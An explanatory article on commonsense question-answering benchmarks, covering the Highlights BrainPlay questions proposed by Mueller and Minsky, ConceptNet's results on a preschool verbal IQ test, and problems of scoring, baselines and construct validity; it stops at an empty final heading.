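# Commonsense question-answering benchmarks built from everyday experience

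## What everyday questions are meant to test, and the four kinds of benchmark

Commonsense question-answering benchmarks are sets of questions that researchers use to measure how well computer programs handle matters most people find obvious. They are part of natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that read and write human language. Some of the questions come from children's magazines, intelligence tests or school exams. Others come from stories that online workers wrote for small payments, or from stories generated by programs. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, counted more than 80 new question-answering and reading-comprehension datasets in the two years before their survey, and remarked that commonsense reasoning deserved a separate survey.

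A typical everyday question is whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Davis and Marcus put it at the start of their review of the field, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. To answer, a person needs to know that a pin is hard, narrow and pointed, that a carrot is softer and gives way, and that the carrot does not close up again once the pin is out. The person also has to combine these facts on the spot, since hardly anyone has memorised a rule about pins and carrots. People use the same knowledge when they read. Someone who reads that a pin came out of a carrot and "it had a hole" takes "it" to be the carrot, without noticing the ambiguity. Davis and Marcus also gave examples from outside language, such as a robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach in the glass and should not pour the wine.

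### Common sense as a research problem

Getting a program to do this has been a known problem almost since the field began. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) observed that programmers were doing interesting work on problems that require high intelligence in people, but machines still could not reproduce "certain elementary verbal reasoning processes" that almost anyone can carry out. He proposed a program called the advice taker, which people could improve just by telling it things in a formal language. By his criterion, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows. If someone tells such a program that the pin is in the carrot and the carrot is in the fridge, it should conclude without prompting that the pin is in the fridge.

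McCarthy's criterion is mostly about inference. Thirty years later, in *Automating Common Sense*, the opening chapter of a 1990 book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis defined common sense to include facts as well. His definition covers what every schoolchild knows about the world, together with ways of drawing obvious conclusions from that knowledge. Davis uses an example from Beatrix Potter's *The Tale of Benjamin Bunny*, in which Peter eats nothing, says he would like to go home, and soon afterwards drops half the onions. Five-year-olds follow this easily, but Davis found that it involves concepts of quantity, space, time, physics, goals, plans, needs and communication. For instance, a listener has to know that Peter must have been carrying the onions to drop them, that he still has the other half, and that home is somewhere else.

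Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone in a society knows about objects, bodies, people and events without having been formally taught it. Rogers and colleagues distinguish it from other knowledge by what people expect one another to know. People expect the average speaker to know that bananas are yellow, but not that Dante was born in Florence, though exactly what commonsense knowledge includes varies with age and culture.

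People differ in what they consider common sense, which makes it somewhat harder to write a test. For *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people to rate English statements from a pool of 4,407, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. For the claim that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89 per cent agreed, yet all the raters believed that most others would. People agreed much more often on simple, literal statements, so this variation is less of a problem for the carrot question than for anything close to a proverb or an opinion. Still, Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of existing benchmarks in which a second round of labelling contradicted up to a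 quarter of the official answers.

Researchers have tried to give machines this knowledge in two main ways. One is to build a knowledge base, a collection of facts that a program can query. For example, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built ConceptNet from statements contributed by web users. Each entry, such as "a fawn is a deer", links two concepts by one of about twenty relations. The other way is to train a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. After the words "I pulled out the pin and saw the hole in the", a good language model gives "carrot" a much higher probability than "pin", although nobody entered a fact about either.

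### Four kinds of benchmark

Answering an everyday-experience question takes commonsense knowledge that is neither stated in the question nor taught in school. *Using Thought-Provoking Children's Questions to Drive Artificial Intelligence Research* (Mueller and Minsky, 2018) takes its questions from the children's magazine *Highlights*, including why every key does not open every lock. *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015) presents questions that Davis made up, the best known being whether it is possible to fold a watermelon. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) gives examples in the style of an intelligence test for small children, such as why it is bad to put a knife in your mouth, or what to do if you see an adult you don't know lying in the street.

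School science exams contain similar-looking questions but are meant to measure what pupils learned from a science curriculum. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes how Aristo, a question-answering system from the Allen Institute for AI, came to pass such exams from New York State. One eighth-grade question is about the particles in a block of iron as it melts. To choose the right option, a pupil needs to know from the syllabus that particles move faster at higher temperatures, and from common sense that melting something involves heating it.

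A reading-comprehension set pairs a passage with questions that a reader can answer from it. *MCTest* (Richardson, 2013), for example, is a set of fictional stories with multiple-choice questions about each. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) gives Burges's definition of success on this kind of test. A machine comprehends a passage if, for any question about it that most native speakers can answer correctly, the machine can produce an answer those speakers would accept. This definition implicitly requires a good deal of common sense, because native speakers use knowledge that the story doesn't state.

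In a simulated-story task, a program simulates a small artificial world and generates both the stories and the answers. For *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), Weston, Bordes and colleagues built a simulator at Facebook modelled on old text adventure games. Its characters walk between rooms and pick up, hand over and drop objects. The simulator turns each action into a plain English sentence and records where everything is, so it can work out the answer to any question it generates. In one story, John picks up a football in the playground while Bob goes to the kitchen, and the question is where the football is.

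### Reading a score

The score alone is weak evidence about any of these. Its value depends on who wrote the items and for whom, where the information needed to answer them is found, how systems answer and how the answers are scored, which people the system is compared with, and what shortcuts it can use.

A test reflects its author's purpose. People who write school exams want to tell pupils apart, so they leave out whatever every pupil already knows. Davis's main objection to using such exams to test machines is that the omitted knowledge is often exactly what programs lack. The editors of *Highlights* want to get children between five and twelve thinking. Researchers who write items for machines usually have the weaknesses of current systems in mind, which slants the items they write. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models.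 Of these, 43.3 per cent had new handcrafted items, 38.2 per cent used human exams or other existing sources, and 31.2 per cent had items generated by language models. Many benchmarks mixed several sources.

The information needed to answer a question can be in the passage, in a syllabus, or in neither. Rogers and colleagues treat this as a continuum. At one end, the test provides a single text that contains the answer. Further along, the answer is somewhere in a collection of texts, or the reader needs both the text and unstated knowledge. At the far end, there is no text. Questions about the same passage can fall at different points on this scale. A reader can find the fact that Peter wants to go home in the sentences about him. Those sentences do not state that he had been carrying onions, so the reader has to infer it using their own knowledge of what dropping is.

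Benchmarks also differ in the form of the answer. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark and let the author control what the system must rule out. But good wrong options are hard to write, and a system that guesses among four options gets about a quarter of the questions right. Open-ended questions, which the system answers in its own words, prevent that kind of guessing, but they usually have acceptable answers besides the one on file. Asked what might happen when you put a bee in your pocket, one child will mention the sting and another will worry about the bee. Mueller and Minsky therefore wanted human judges for many of their questions. Weston and colleagues instead limited every answer to a single word or a list of words, which a program can mark as right or wrong.

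A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions. Only 32.4 per cent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with one. What a baseline means depends on which people are chosen. Ohlsson and colleagues used a commercial intelligence test whose publisher had tried the items on a large sample of children, reportedly 1,700, so they could compare a program with the average child of a given age. Weston and colleagues reasoned that anyone who can read the language could score 100 per cent on their stories. Davis insisted that the items be easy for ordinary people, since otherwise the test may set a standard that no human could meet.

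Nguyen and colleagues reject the idea of a single human level. They scored 35 language models and a group of people on how often each sided with the majority and how often each predicted it correctly, then compared each model with the spread of human scores. The top model did as well as or better than 64.5 per cent of the participants, and 25 of the 35 fell below the human median. This is a useful alternative to a single baseline, but it measures agreement with a crowd. Some small, older models matched or beat much more capable ones, which suggests that the score reflects something other than the ability to answer everyday questions correctly.

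A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. If five systems all get 98 or 99 questions right out of 100, for example, their ranking may depend on one question with a faulty answer key. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that language models score above human level on so many benchmarks that some researchers fear running out of difficult tasks. Some everyday questions have also become easy. In 2015, Davis knew of no program that could say whether you can fold a watermelon, but current chatbots answer this easily.

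A high score may also come from a shortcut, a pattern in a test that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Davis cites a fourth-grade question about the name for the movement of soil by wind or water. A web search for nearly those words returns dozens of pages that use them to define erosion, so a program can answer correctly by matching the phrase, without knowing what soil is. Test writers can create shortcuts by accident. If every odd scenario in a test is impossible, a program that always answers "impossible" gets full marks. Davis's remedy was to mix in scenarios that are possible but too pointless for anyone to have written about, such as putting a tomato on top of a watermelon. Another safeguard is the input-removal control, in which researchers withhold the passage or the question and see how far scores fall. If scores barely fall, the system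 was not relying on the withheld text.

### Isolating one ability

The carrot question does a poor job of isolating one ability, because a wrong answer can have several causes. A system that says the hole is in the pin may not know that pins are harder than carrots, may know this but fail to apply it to this event, or may have misread the sentence. An answer may also be marked wrong because the marking program could not parse it.

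Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark authors to measure only the phenomenon they care about. They say this is hard for commonsense reasoning, because reasoning is difficult to separate from what a model already knows, and they suggest testing the knowledge directly first and adjusting the scores. For the carrot question, that would mean asking separately whether the pin or the carrot is harder and what happens when a hard point presses into something soft. A system that answers both correctly but still says the hole is in the pin has trouble combining facts. If it gets the first question wrong, it has a gap in its knowledge, and its answer about the hole is little evidence about its reasoning.

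Weston and colleagues built their simulated stories around this idea, which they took from software testing, where programmers check each small function before they check the whole program. One of their 20 tasks requires a single fact from the story, another requires two, and another three. A system that can say where Mary is after reading that she went to the office, but loses track of John's football, has trouble chaining facts together. They contrasted their tasks with MCTest and Aristo's science exams, where one question can require deduction, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to, so a failure gives researchers little idea of what to fix.

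The tasks achieve that clarity by limiting their coverage. The simulated world has a vocabulary of about 150 words, and a typical task involves four characters, six places and three objects. The training stories also deliberately contain whatever common sense the test stories require. For example, a system learns from the training stories that hungry characters go to the kitchen. The tasks therefore test whether a system can use common sense it has just been given, not whether it has acquired any elsewhere, as a child does. Davis went further, arguing that stories generated from a world model its makers already understand well cannot lead anyone to a richer model of the everyday world.

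## Questions from the children's magazine Highlights

*Highlights* is an American monthly magazine for children that has for decades carried a column of questions for readers to think about. According to Highlights, the educators Garry Cleveland Myers and Caroline Clark Myers, a married couple, started the magazine in 1946. The column is now called Brain Play and was earlier called Headwork. Ohio Cooperative Living's *Fun with a purpose*, an article about the magazine's 75th anniversary, gives two recent examples, one asking for things that soap can't clean and the other asking what children would paint if their pictures came alive. The questions are deliberately open-ended, and a 1986 Highlights text about Headwork had the subtitle "Open ended questions except a few for the very young". The column is separate from brainPLAY, a puzzle magazine that Highlights sells for children seven and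 up.

Erik Mueller, who had worked on IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and Henry Minsky proposed using the column as a test for AI systems in a 2015 paper, which they were still revising in 2018. They expected that questions that make five- to twelve-year-olds think and learn would do the same for programs, and that the answers would show an evaluator how a program reasons. They conclude that if AI systems can't answer questions that young children can, it is hard to call those systems intelligent.

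A program that has no idea what might happen if you put a bee in your pocket lacks something that a seven-year-old has, but a program that answers every question in the column well could still be far from a child's intelligence in other ways. The closing challenge does not imply otherwise. This limitation hardly mattered in 2015, when programs struggled with much easier tasks, but it matters more now that programs can easily produce fluent answers.

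### Answers and generalisations

The input is a question with no accompanying passage or picture. The system outputs the answer, or several if the question has more than one, and any general lessons it learned by answering.

To answer why every key does not open every lock, a system might start from a few things a child knows: a key goes into a lock and turns, keys have notches in different places, and the front door key does not open the bicycle lock. From these it can answer that a lock turns only for a key of the right shape. Another answer is about why people use locks. If any key opened any lock, burglars could use their own house keys to break in, and nobody would bother to lock anything. "Why" covers both mechanism and purpose, so a good response probably includes both.

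For the second output, the system has to make a statement that applies to more than keys. One candidate is that anything meant to let some people in and keep others out has to differ from owner to owner, which also explains why a class of thirty should not share one password. Another is that parts made to fit each other usually don't fit other things, which also applies to jar lids and jigsaw pieces. Both are true, and they come from different halves of the answer.

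Mueller and Minsky wanted this second output because they considered the ability to make new knowledge from old, as new goals require, a hallmark of human-level intelligence. They thought most answers to the column's questions were unlikely to be in a store of facts, so a system would have to construct them. That assumption is weaker now that developers train language models on a large part of the public web, which includes plenty of pages explaining how locks work. It may still hold for stranger questions, such as the one about the bee. The paper, which includes some of the questions, has also been online since 2015, so a current model may have been trained on them.

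It is also hard to tell whether a system has learned anything, because it can write a generalisation without getting any better at the next problem. A more convincing check would be to ask a related question before and after it generalises, such as why a school shouldn't give every locker the same combination, and see whether the answer improves. A chatbot's stored parameters normally stay the same while it answers, so whatever it works out about keys lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the product saves notes. For such a system, the second output measures whether it can state a general rule, which is worth measuring but is less than learning.

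### What the 244 questions contain

Mueller and Minsky collected the 244 BrainPlay questions, roughly 20 per issue, from the magazine's issues for the year 2000. They labelled each question by its form, its class, how many answers it has, what class of answer it needs, and the kinds of knowledge and reasoning involved in answering it. By their count, 87 per cent of the questions are open-ended. The labels cover a wide range of subjects, including descriptions, word meanings, what-if cases, physical actions, personal experience, plants, the human body, emotions, and letters of the alphabet.

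The questions most often require knowledge of scripts, which 30 per cent of them need. A script, as Roger Schank and Robert Abelson used the word in the 1970s, is a stereotyped situation that people know by heart. The usual example is a restaurant, where everyone knows that the waiter brings a menu, the food comes after the order and the bill comes last. Another 15 per cent of the questions need knowledge of plans and goals, and 12 per cent need everyday physics, such as what falls, spills or breaks.

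The most common reasoning label is retrieval, at 38 per cent, which means recalling something the child already knows. Simulation, at 25 per cent, means imagining how an event will unfold, as when a child pictures the bee in the dark pocket and then the hand going in. Planning, which is finding steps that lead to a goal, accounts for 23 per cent, and comparison for 19 per cent. These four figures add up to 105 per cent, so some questions need more than one kind of reasoning.

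The order of the questions is a rough measure of difficulty, because the editors put the easier ones first. Mueller and Minsky correlated each label with a question's position in the column. Questions about caring tend to come later (a correlation of 0.31), as do those that need planning (0.26) or knowledge of plans and goals (0.23). Questions involving physical actions tend to come earlier (−0.22), as do those about the human body (−0.19), those answered with something other than words (−0.17) and those that need only retrieval (−0.14).

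These correlations are weak, and even the largest accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in position. With 244 questions, a correlation smaller than about 0.13 could easily be due to chance, and the correlations for simulation and arithmetic are right at that threshold. The evidence that the editors order questions by difficulty is also a 1964 interview with the magazine's founders. The questions come from 36 years later, so the interview doesn't establish whether the editors still followed that practice.

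The earliest items in the column, presumably the easiest for a child, include some that involve doing something with the body, which a text-only program can't do. Retrieval is also at the easy end, and a program with a large store of facts should do well there too. Because the column is ordered by difficulty for children, we should not expect a program's errors to cluster at the end.

Mueller and Minsky also argued that the questions span many aspects of intelligence. To support this, they matched their labels to the eleven parts of a standard textbook, *The Cognitive Neurosciences*. Six parts have a match, including perception, memory, language and social life. The parts on visual attention, consciousness and development have none, and, as expected, neither do the two closing parts, on methods and on society. This is decent evidence of breadth, but it only compares headings. A single question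 about a smell would be enough to produce a match for smell, and the comparison doesn't show how well the column tests any of these abilities.

### Marking answers that have no key

Mueller and Minsky judged that an evaluator could grade 103 of the 244 questions (42 per cent) against an answer key. The other 141 need human judges.

"Open-ended" here describes how the child answers, so an open-ended question can still have one right answer. "What is the capital of France?" is an example from outside the column. Since 42 per cent of the BrainPlay questions have an answer key and only 13 per cent are not open-ended, at least 70 or so must be questions that the child answers in their own words and a marker can check against a list.

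It is hard to write an answer key for the remaining questions, for different reasons, and the two recent questions from the anniversary article illustrate two of them. For things that soap can't clean, each item a child names can be judged right or wrong, but there is no complete list of right answers. A book and a laptop are both good answers, but a marker with a key would have to decide whether to accept a clever one like "a bad reputation." The question about the painting that comes to life has no correct answer, though a judge can still tell a better answer from a worse one by asking whether the child has taken the premise seriously. A child who would paint a lost dog has thought about it. A child who would paint a tiger may have thought about it even more, or not at all, and the judge would need to ask a follow-up question to find out.

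Generalisations make this worse. Both lessons about keys above are true and useful, but if the answer key listed only one, the other would count as wrong.

Human judges can recognise good answers that nobody foresaw, but their ratings are inconsistent. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to rate on a five-point scale whether a machine could truthfully give a certain reply. Only 47 per cent of the survey responses passed all the quality checks, which included showing one dialogue twice. Workers who passed and had picked 1 or 5 picked the same number again more than 80 per cent of the time, but ratings in the middle were much less stable. When workers had to explain their low or middling ratings, 80 of the 215 explanations were too unclear to classify. Trained judges would do better than strangers giving quick,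 low-paid ratings. But the BrainPlay questions that need judges tend to have middling answers, so a test would need several judges for each answer and a written guide.

Researchers today would probably hand much of this work to language models. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) used them in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* to detect replies in which a chatbot presents itself as human-like. Three models from different companies judged whether each reply contained a certain behaviour, such as a claim to have a body. Each model judged every reply three times, and the researchers counted the behaviour as present when at least two of the three models did. The models agreed with human raters about as well as the human raters agreed with each other.

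That result carries over only in part. The judges had a definition in front of them and a narrow question to answer, whether a reply contains a claim to have a body, which is much easier to pin down than whether an answer about a living painting is any good. One could split the broad question into narrow ones. For the keys, a judge could check whether the answer mentions that keys differ in shape, and whether it mentions burglars or something like them. This doesn't help much with the painting, because it works only where people can say in advance what a good answer contains, which is roughly where a generous answer key would have worked too.

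Another option is to collect answers from many people and give credit for the common ones, as ProtoQA, a later set of everyday questions, does. For BrainPlay, this would favor ordinary answers, but the column is meant to encourage inventive ones.

### How far the column differs from a school test

Mueller and Minsky compared their questions with three other tests of the time. They argued that Aristo's science exams probe knowledge that pupils studied in school, whereas BrainPlay explores "knowledge any child acquires simply through experience". The children's questions also encourage a child to make new connections, while exam questions check ones already learned. MCTest measures whether a system can read a story and combine information from it, and its questions are designed to be answerable without a knowledge base. The children's questions need knowledge and experience that no text supplies.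 Mueller and Minsky found the questions in Weston's simulated stories, now usually called the bAbI tasks, very simple and restricted by comparison.

Against MCTest and bAbI, the contrast holds. A BrainPlay question comes with no story, and no simulator knows what happens to the bee.

The contrast with science exams is weaker, because some of Mueller and Minsky's own items, including some about time zones and idioms, depend on schooling or reading. Another example is "In what year will you be able to register to vote?" A child has to add the voting age to their year of birth, so a child born in 1992 gets 2010. Hardly any child works out the voting age from experience. Someone has to tell them, at school or at home around election time. The sum can also be wrong, since some American states let people register before they turn 18.

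The border is blurry. A child whose grandmother lives in California may learn about time zones from being told that it's too early to call her. Children pick up idioms by hearing them, just as they learn that bananas are yellow, but a child who speaks another language at home will have heard fewer. These items don't make the column a school test, but they do mean that "any child" is too strong. A wrong answer about time zones, for example, may only mean that nobody has told the child or the program about them.

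The claim about making new connections also fits poorly with the 38 per cent of questions that need retrieval. Some of those will need another kind of reasoning too, since the labels overlap. The ones that need only retrieval differ from easy exam questions only in where the child learned the fact, and that difference would not apply to a program that learned both kinds of fact from the same text.

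Most of the column seems to test what Mueller and Minsky wanted it to. Someone building a benchmark from it should probably first remove the items that depend on civics, geography and vocabulary, or at least report them separately. Otherwise the score combines those items with the rest, and the comparison with Aristo was supposed to keep the two apart.

### What nobody has measured

The proposal rests on 244 questions from one year of one magazine. Another year might have had fewer questions about planning or more about computers. Mueller and Minsky also devised the labels themselves, and deciding whether a question takes simulation or retrieval to answer is partly a judgement about how a child thinks. A child whose friend once caught a bee will retrieve an answer that another child has to simulate.

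They collected no answers from children. This matters because the whole argument starts from the premise that young children can answer these questions, and the evidence for it is that experienced editors print them for children. That is reasonable evidence for the column as a whole, but it gives no human baseline, such as the share of five-year-olds who can explain a lock or whether most nine-year-olds can manage the voting question. A five-year-old and a twelve-year-old read the same page, and presumably the younger one can't answer all the questions. Without children's answers, nobody could say that a program performs like a child of seven, or of any age.

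Mueller and Minsky ran no system on the BrainPlay questions either, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published run of them on a modern language model. One possible reason is that a magazine publisher owns the questions, and Mueller and Minsky needed its permission to use them. Another is that more than half would require a panel of judges, while researchers could download other everyday questions with the answers attached.

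Current models would very likely do well on most of the 103 questions with a key and write something sensible about the bee, though this is a guess from how they handle similar questions. The 141 questions would be more interesting to run, because they could show whether models' answers vary as much as those of a class of children or are all sensible in much the same way.

### "Are you ticklish?"

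Some of the questions, such as "Are you ticklish?", are about the child, including what they remember, what they like and how they have grown in the past year. Others have the child do something.

This is about the easiest question on the page for a child, who remembers being tickled, or giggles at the thought, and says yes. A judge can't check the answer and would accept yes or no from any child who seemed sincere.

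A language model asked whether it is ticklish can't truthfully say "yes," because it has no skin. "No" is literally true but misleading, since in conversation it suggests someone who has been tickled and didn't mind. The truthful answer is that nobody can tickle it because it has no body. The model could add that most people are ticklish, often on the soles of the feet, and that people generally can't tickle themselves. Those facts would show commonsense knowledge, but the question doesn't ask for them.

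Ticklishness takes a body that someone can touch, and a program on a server doesn't have one, so a language model isn't ticklish whether or not it has experiences. The answer to "Are you sad?" does depend on whether it has experiences, which people disagree about. A robot with pressure sensors under a rubber skin, and a program that makes it squirm, would be a harder case.

Gros and colleagues offer the closest evidence on what people think a machine can truthfully say in such cases. They showed each participant a short exchange in which the participant speaks and "Robot R" replies. They described R to some as a friendly humanoid robot of the future and to others as a chatbot on a phone or smart speaker. The replies came from nine sources, including a collection of one-sentence self-descriptions that dialogue researchers use to give chatbots a personality. Participants judged about half of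 those self-descriptions impossible for a machine to say truthfully. Among the understandable reasons people gave for low ratings, the most common was that machines can't have feelings or preferences.

Giving R a body made little difference. With one source of routine booking dialogues excluded, the average rating for "possible" was 3.62 for the humanoid and 3.48 for the chatbot. One would expect a larger gap for the ticklishness question, since it is about a body, but the study had too few ratings per reply to compare individual replies.

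Models do get this kind of question wrong. In 2022 Gros and colleagues told the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, that it was an AI assistant, and gave it lines from people that had tended to draw unsuitable replies. Even so, participants thought a machine couldn't truthfully give about 17 per cent of its answers. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four chatbots from 2024 with openers such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", which could have appeared in the magazine. The chatbots claimed to have a body less often than they showed other kinds of human-like behaviour, but one, asked how it dealt with uncomfortable situations, replied that it took deep breaths and sometimes stepped outside for a few minutes.

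OpenAI (2025) sets rules for such moments in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version says that by default the model should not lie, even with kind white lies, though it may answer "how are you?" naturally. In one example, a user who feels a bit sad asks how the model is doing. Saying that cosmic rays have been getting it down breaks the rules because the model is pretending to have feelings. Saying flatly that it is a language model without feelings also breaks them because it is cold. OpenAI approves of a reply that the model is "chugging along as always", followed by an offer to talk.

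By those rules, a good reply to "Are you ticklish?" would probably be a light one that mentions having no feet. But a cold, flat reply gives a judge the clearest evidence that the model has its facts straight, while a charming one may leave the judge unsure. A test that includes personal questions therefore needs a marking guide that excludes manner from the score.

The same rules let a user ask for fiction, so someone running the test could tell the model to answer as an eight-year-old would. Then "yes, especially under my arms" would not be a lie, because nobody expects the truth from an invented child. But the item would test whether the model knows what eight-year-olds typically say, which is a kind of commonsense knowledge, whereas a child reading the magazine is describing their own body.

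One could also rewrite the item in the third person. For example, a boy's sister touches his foot with a feather, and he shrieks and pulls it away. Is he ticklish? Any model can answer this version truthfully, and it has an answer key. But it requires inference, whereas the child could answer the original from memory. It is also now a very short story followed by a question, which is closer to MCTest than to anything in the column. It is probably better to leave items about the child's own life out of the score and use the model's replies to them as a separate check on whether it describes itself truthfully.

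## A preschool intelligence test given to a knowledge base

Psychologist Stellan Ohlsson, computer scientist Robert Sloan and two colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago gave ConceptNet, the knowledge base of web users' statements, the verbal part of a children's intelligence test. They used the third edition of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence (WPPSI-III), a commercial test for children between four and seven and a quarter. Psychologists use it, for instance, to check whether a child's development is delayed. The test came with children's answers to compare a program with, which Mueller and Minsky did not have.

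Most earlier researchers who ran programs on human verbal tests used multiple-choice questions, such as the analogies in American college entrance exams, and programs did fairly well on those. Ohlsson and colleagues wanted to find where programs fell short of young children. In December 2014 they typed "Why is it bad to put a knife in your mouth" into three search engines and found no useful answer in the top five results from any of them.

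### What the five subtests demand

The psychologist sits alone with the child, who answers in their own words. The real questions are secret, so the examples here are ones Ohlsson and colleagues made up in the same style.

Vocabulary items, such as "What is a house?", require the child to recall what a word means rather than things merely associated with it. Information items cover everyday facts, such as where to find a penguin. In Similarities items, the child completes a sentence like "Pen and pencil are both ...", which requires recalling two meanings and finding what they have in common.

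In Word Reasoning, the child solves a riddle with up to three clues. If "You can see through it" isn't enough, the psychologist adds that it is square and you can open it. A child who first thought of a glass of water now has to find something that fits both clues. In Comprehension, most questions begin with "why", such as why people shake hands, and the child has to explain. Psychologists associate Comprehension with common sense more than any of the other four subtests.

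### How ConceptNet came to answer "box"

Each ConceptNet entry is a triple of two concepts and a relation, such as (fawn, IsA, deer). It also has a number for its strength and a flag to mark the few negative facts, such as that penguins can't fly. Researchers later used these triples to build CommonsenseQA, a set of questions written by crowd workers.

A list of triples can only be used to answer questions about facts somebody has entered. A companion program, AnalogySpace, guesses at the rest. It arranges the triples in a table, or matrix, with a row for each concept and a column for each feature. A feature is a relation with one side filled in, such as "is part of a car" or "is alive". The row for "steering wheel" has +1 under "is part of a car", −1 under "is alive", and blanks in the many columns where no user has entered a fact about steering wheels.

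AnalogySpace then approximates this matrix using a truncated singular value decomposition, which replaces *A* with a product *UΣVᵀ* that keeps only the *k* strongest patterns in the data. Ohlsson and colleagues set *k* to 500 and got similar results for values from 200 to 600. Representing 22,000 concepts with only 500 patterns makes similar concepts take on each other's features. If users have said that cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but have called only dogs pets, the approximation will also give "cat" a positive value for being a pet.

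"Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?" went through these steps:

1. The program checked whether the question was about a colour or a number, because those had their own routines. It was about neither.
2. It recognised a why-question, removed the opening words, and restricted the answer to seven relations, including Causes, UsedFor and MotivatedByGoal.
3. ConceptNet's language tools turned the remaining words into four concepts: "put", "sunscreen", "put sunscreen" and "summer".
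4. The program dropped "put" and "sunscreen", since "put sunscreen" already contained them.
5. It multiplied the matrix by a list of numbers marking the two concepts left. In effect, this adds their two rows together and gives every feature a score.
6. It returned the highest-scoring feature with one of the seven relations, which was "UsedFor box".

The method finds features associated with the words in the question, without checking whether they explain, for example, why anyone would put on sunscreen. Sometimes these features happen to be an explanation, as with "Causes become clean" for "Why do we shower?" and "UsedFor store food" for the question about kitchen refrigerators. The method answered "Where does your food go when you swallow it" with "AtLocation refrigerator", and the knife question with "UsedFor cut", which the team marked wrong even though it is related to knives.

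### What norming adds

The publisher tries out the items on a large sample of children, a step psychologists call norming. Psychologists use the resulting tables to convert a child's points into a position among children of the same age. On each subtest, this position is a scaled score from 1 to 19, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of children score between 7 and 13. Verbal IQ combines three subtests on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

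The WPPSI-III's tables, which BrainPlay lacks, make it possible to compare how hard two sets of questions are for children. ConceptNet earned 20 points each on Information and Vocabulary, but for a child who has just turned four, that score is average on Information and well above average on Vocabulary. BrainPlay also lacks a marking guide like the one from the WPPSI-III's publisher, which gives long lists of typical right and wrong answers to each question.

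Ohlsson marked the answers in two ways. Strict scoring counted only ConceptNet's top answer, while relaxed scoring counted the best of its top five.

| Subtest | Points (strict) | Scaled score at age four (strict) | Scaled score at age four (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 20 | 13 | 14 |
| Similarities | 24 | 13 | 19 |
| Information | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| Word Reasoning | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehension | 2 | 7 | 7 |

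The standard verbal IQ is calculated from the Information, Word Reasoning and Vocabulary subtests. ConceptNet's scaled scores on these were 10, 7 and 13, which add up to 30, the total for an average child, so its verbal IQ was 100 when scored as a four-year-old. Because a program has no age, the team had to choose which age table to use. The same answers gave ConceptNet a verbal IQ of 88 when scored as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old.

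The result "average for a four-year-old" also depends on which subtests are counted. The publisher lets the psychologist pick any three of the five, as long as at least two come from the standard set. ConceptNet's three best put it at the 79th percentile of four-year-olds, and its three worst put it at the 21st. Compared with seven-year-olds, it was below the 10th percentile with any permitted choice of three.

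The scaled score of 7 for Comprehension also overstates ConceptNet's ability, since it got two points on the whole subtest. A 7 is one standard deviation below average, and about one in six children who have just turned four score that low or lower. The test has little room to register low ability at that age, so a system that can explain almost nothing loses only a few scaled points on Comprehension.

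Relaxed scoring made a real difference only for Similarities, where the scaled score rose from 13 to 19, the top of the scale. ConceptNet often had a right answer among its five best but ranked something else above it. The strict score had also been 19 with the previous release of ConceptNet, but an update that added only about 5 per cent more concepts lowered it by two standard deviations.

### Secret items and hand-written code

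Publishers of normed tests keep the questions confidential because a child who has seen them can't take the test properly, so Ohlsson and colleagues reported none of them. Readers learn that ConceptNet earned two points on Comprehension, but not for which question or what its wrong answers were. The made-up items give some idea of its errors. After three clues describing a big yellowish-brown African cat with a mane, ConceptNet's five best answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Davis thinks AI researchers should never accept a test on these terms, because being able to discuss a program's answers to specific questions matters more than a publisher's name.

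In *An Approach to Evaluate AI Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues first tried ConceptNet on questions they had written themselves, before the intelligence test, and called the results quite strong on the whole. People who write both the questions and the program can easily favour the program without meaning to, which an outside test helps to avoid. Davis accepts that this bias is a legitimate worry but expects it to distort results less than using tests designed for people.

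ConceptNet also couldn't answer the test questions directly, so the team wrote just under 500 lines of Python to turn them into queries. Many of those lines fix specific failures. At first almost every question about colour got the answer "blue", including the one about snow, so they added a special routine. "What is made out of wood" produced an answer about a couple making out until they removed the words "made out of". They never fixed "What is a saw used for?", which got "An eye is used to see" because the language tools treated "saw" as the past tense of "see".

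Even step 4 above, dropping single words, was a judgement call. Without it, the top answer to why people shake hands involved an epileptic fit. With it, the answers were about thanking, flirting and meeting a friend, but the top answer for where to find a teacher changed from a school to a band. The team decided to drop the words before they ran the real questions, which is the right order. Still, the IQ of 100 is a score for ConceptNet and the code together. The team also tried Cyc, an older and more formal knowledge base, but couldn't get it to answer more than a few of their sample questions. They attributed this partly to not being Cyc experts, so an IQ for Cyc would mostly have measured their skill at using it.

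### Does a program have a mental age?

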